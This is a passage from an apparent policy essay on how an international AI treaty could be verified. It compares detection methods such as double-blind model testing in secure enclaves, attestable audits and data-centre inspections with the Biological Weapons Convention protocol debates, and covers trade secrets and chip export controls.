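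Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a state with frontier developers is cheating. The table below applies the formula for what a clean return proves to these figures, and shows how much suspicion should remain if the checks find nothing.

| Scheme | If cheats commit all three breaches | If cheats only switch off filters |
|---|---|---|
| Convention-type form | 20% | 20% |
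| Form that a secretariat checks | 12% | 19% |
| Protocol-type scheme | 2% | 17% |

A government or company that knows the rules will choose the breach that is hardest to find, and then even full investigations barely reduce the reader's suspicion. The protocol-type scheme is therefore weaker than its excellent results in the first column suggest, and an AI treaty should concentrate on improving the weakest check. If a reliable record of filter settings raised the chance of exposing the third breach from 20% to 60%, the remaining suspicion would fall from 17% to 9%.

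### Testing a model without seeing it

Engineers have made the most progress on the problem of understated test results. Checking these results is difficult because developers don't want to hand over their models, and testers don't want to hand over questions that a developer can use to train its next model.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that avoids this problem by using a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software running inside, and the developer and the testers each check that it matches software they have both approved. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the testers send in their encrypted questions. After the test, the testers receive overall scores and the operator shuts the enclave down. Either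 party may hide parts of its own code, but those parts can use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model that Google released in 2025. One set of questions came from the private part of a standard safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied another, on harmful content in a Singaporean context. The researchers reported less than 5% extra computation.

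This is a large advance on a 2024 trial with Britain's AI safety institute and Anthropic. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the trial as a success that took under two hours to run. But according to Trask and colleagues, it used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and a five-row sample of biology questions.

The pilot leaves some problems unsolved for a treaty. Neither set of questions measured uplift on weapons. The method also depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding. In the pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so testers had to rely on the chip makers, which were American companies that the Chinese government might not accept. A test of this kind also shows only how the submitted model performed, and Birch could submit its weaker version.

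*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) addresses the substitution problem with a prototype that lets users confirm that the model they are talking to is the one that passed the audit. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on them without protection, and 21.7 times as much as running it on specialised AI chips. If a treaty required developers to include the filter settings in what users confirm, the same idea could help with Birch's third breach. The customer without filters would see that its version did not match the audited one. But that customer asked for the change and has no reason to report it, so the secretariat would need the records too.

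The other methods range from established to speculative. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 candidate methods for the related task of checking a halt to some kinds of AI research, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of computing centres as usable now, though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also quotes a judgement that the most demanding audits are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". These would combine short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. For exported chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video inspections of data centres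 as relatively established.

| Method | Breach it would help expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting computing centres | Undeclared model | Usable now |
| Video walk-throughs led by an auditor | Undeclared model, by locating chips | Relatively established |
| Whistleblower programmes | All three | Ready to set up, but of uncertain effect |
| Double-blind testing | Understated result | Piloted on a commercial model in 2026 |
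| Confirming that users have the audited model | Removed safeguards, substituted model | Prototype |
| Network taps and checks built into chips | Undeclared model | Need substantial research |
| Continuous audits against active deception | All three | Not yet feasible |

The methods that are ready now mostly depend on people and would work best for detecting undeclared models. A scheme that began today would have inspectors, informants and a promising way to test models, but no dependable way to check whether a filter had stayed on.

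### Weak detection

Mahley's first objection, that the protocol would catch almost nobody, is much weaker for large-scale AI training. The protocol's limit of seven random visits a year would have left nearly all American biological sites unvisited. But if a state had two developers and ten large computing centres, seven visits a year would cover more than half of them.

A state could still hide a data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines seabed clusters and how inspectors might find them by their heat or noise. It is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model. A state seems more likely to put a false label on an ordinary building, as Iraq did.

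The objection is much stronger for copied models and altered safeguards, where any server could be a site. Pearson and colleagues relied on investigations, which they rated highest for deterrence, to deal with cheats. This works for Alder and Birch, which have reputations, offices and staff, but it has little force against someone with a copied model and no company to lose.

### Commercial and defence secrets

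Mahley wanted to keep plant capacities and layouts from visitors. The AI equivalent is a record of how much computing a company used and when, from which a rival could guess its next product. Theft is a larger worry with AI, because a copied model is worth far more than a photograph of a fermenter.

Practice visits helped to answer the objection that biological inspections would expose secrets. Pearson and colleagues list 11 that governments reported between 1996 and 2000, including visits to a vaccine plant in Iran and biodefence sites in Spain and Australia. They also quote Mahley telling Congress in September 2000 that chemical inspections had not exposed sensitive American information, and that he was confident it could be protected equally well in biology. Ten months later he called the risk unacceptable. A pilot can therefore show that secrets are safe without resolving the political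 dispute. Double-blind testing still answers the objection better than anything available in biology did, because testers can measure what the treaty is meant to control without seeing the model.

It helps less with defence secrets, because the existence of a military model, or its score on a biology test, may be secret. The United States and China could each make the argument about military AI that Mahley made about biodefence, that it has the most to lose.

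Mahley also feared that rivals would make false accusations that a company could refute only by giving up secrets. The protocol's drafters responded by providing for a vote on each investigation. An AI treaty could also let an accused developer clear itself through a double-blind test.

### Export controls on chips and models

In a text published by the State Department in 2001, an American negotiator called export controls a "lightning rod" for disagreements over the purpose of the protocol talks. Such disagreements would be harder to manage in AI, because leading chips are scarcer than fermenters and the United States already restricts their sale to several countries, including China. A government that agrees to declare its computing centres will probably ask for chips in return.

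Baker and colleagues suggest that exporters might not need to ban sales of AI chips to whole countries if they could check how buyers use them. Buyers could then get chips in exchange for letting someone confirm that they weren't using them for forbidden work. Importers had no such offer in 2001, when they were asked to accept inspections while the export controls stayed.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using export checks to try out methods that a wider AI agreement could use later. This would give governments practical experience, which the Convention's members never got with inspections. But export checks apply only to foreign buyers, so an American company would use the same chips at home unchecked. India and others have objected to that kind of inequality for decades. Methods that begin as a tool of American export policy may also be hard to present later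 as neutral. Exporting countries could reduce this problem by accepting the same checks on some of their own computing centres from the start.

Models are harder to control than chips, because a developer that publishes a model's files exports it to every country at once. Importing countries would have a good case that a published model should be free to all, and exporting countries would answer that a treaty against weapons assistance must be able to stop the publication of a dangerous one. The Convention's members have argued for more than thirty years over the same conflict, between exchange under Article X and restraint under Article III. An AI treaty would do better to state which models a developer may not publish, with a test and a limit, than to promise both exchange and restraint and leave each government to choose.
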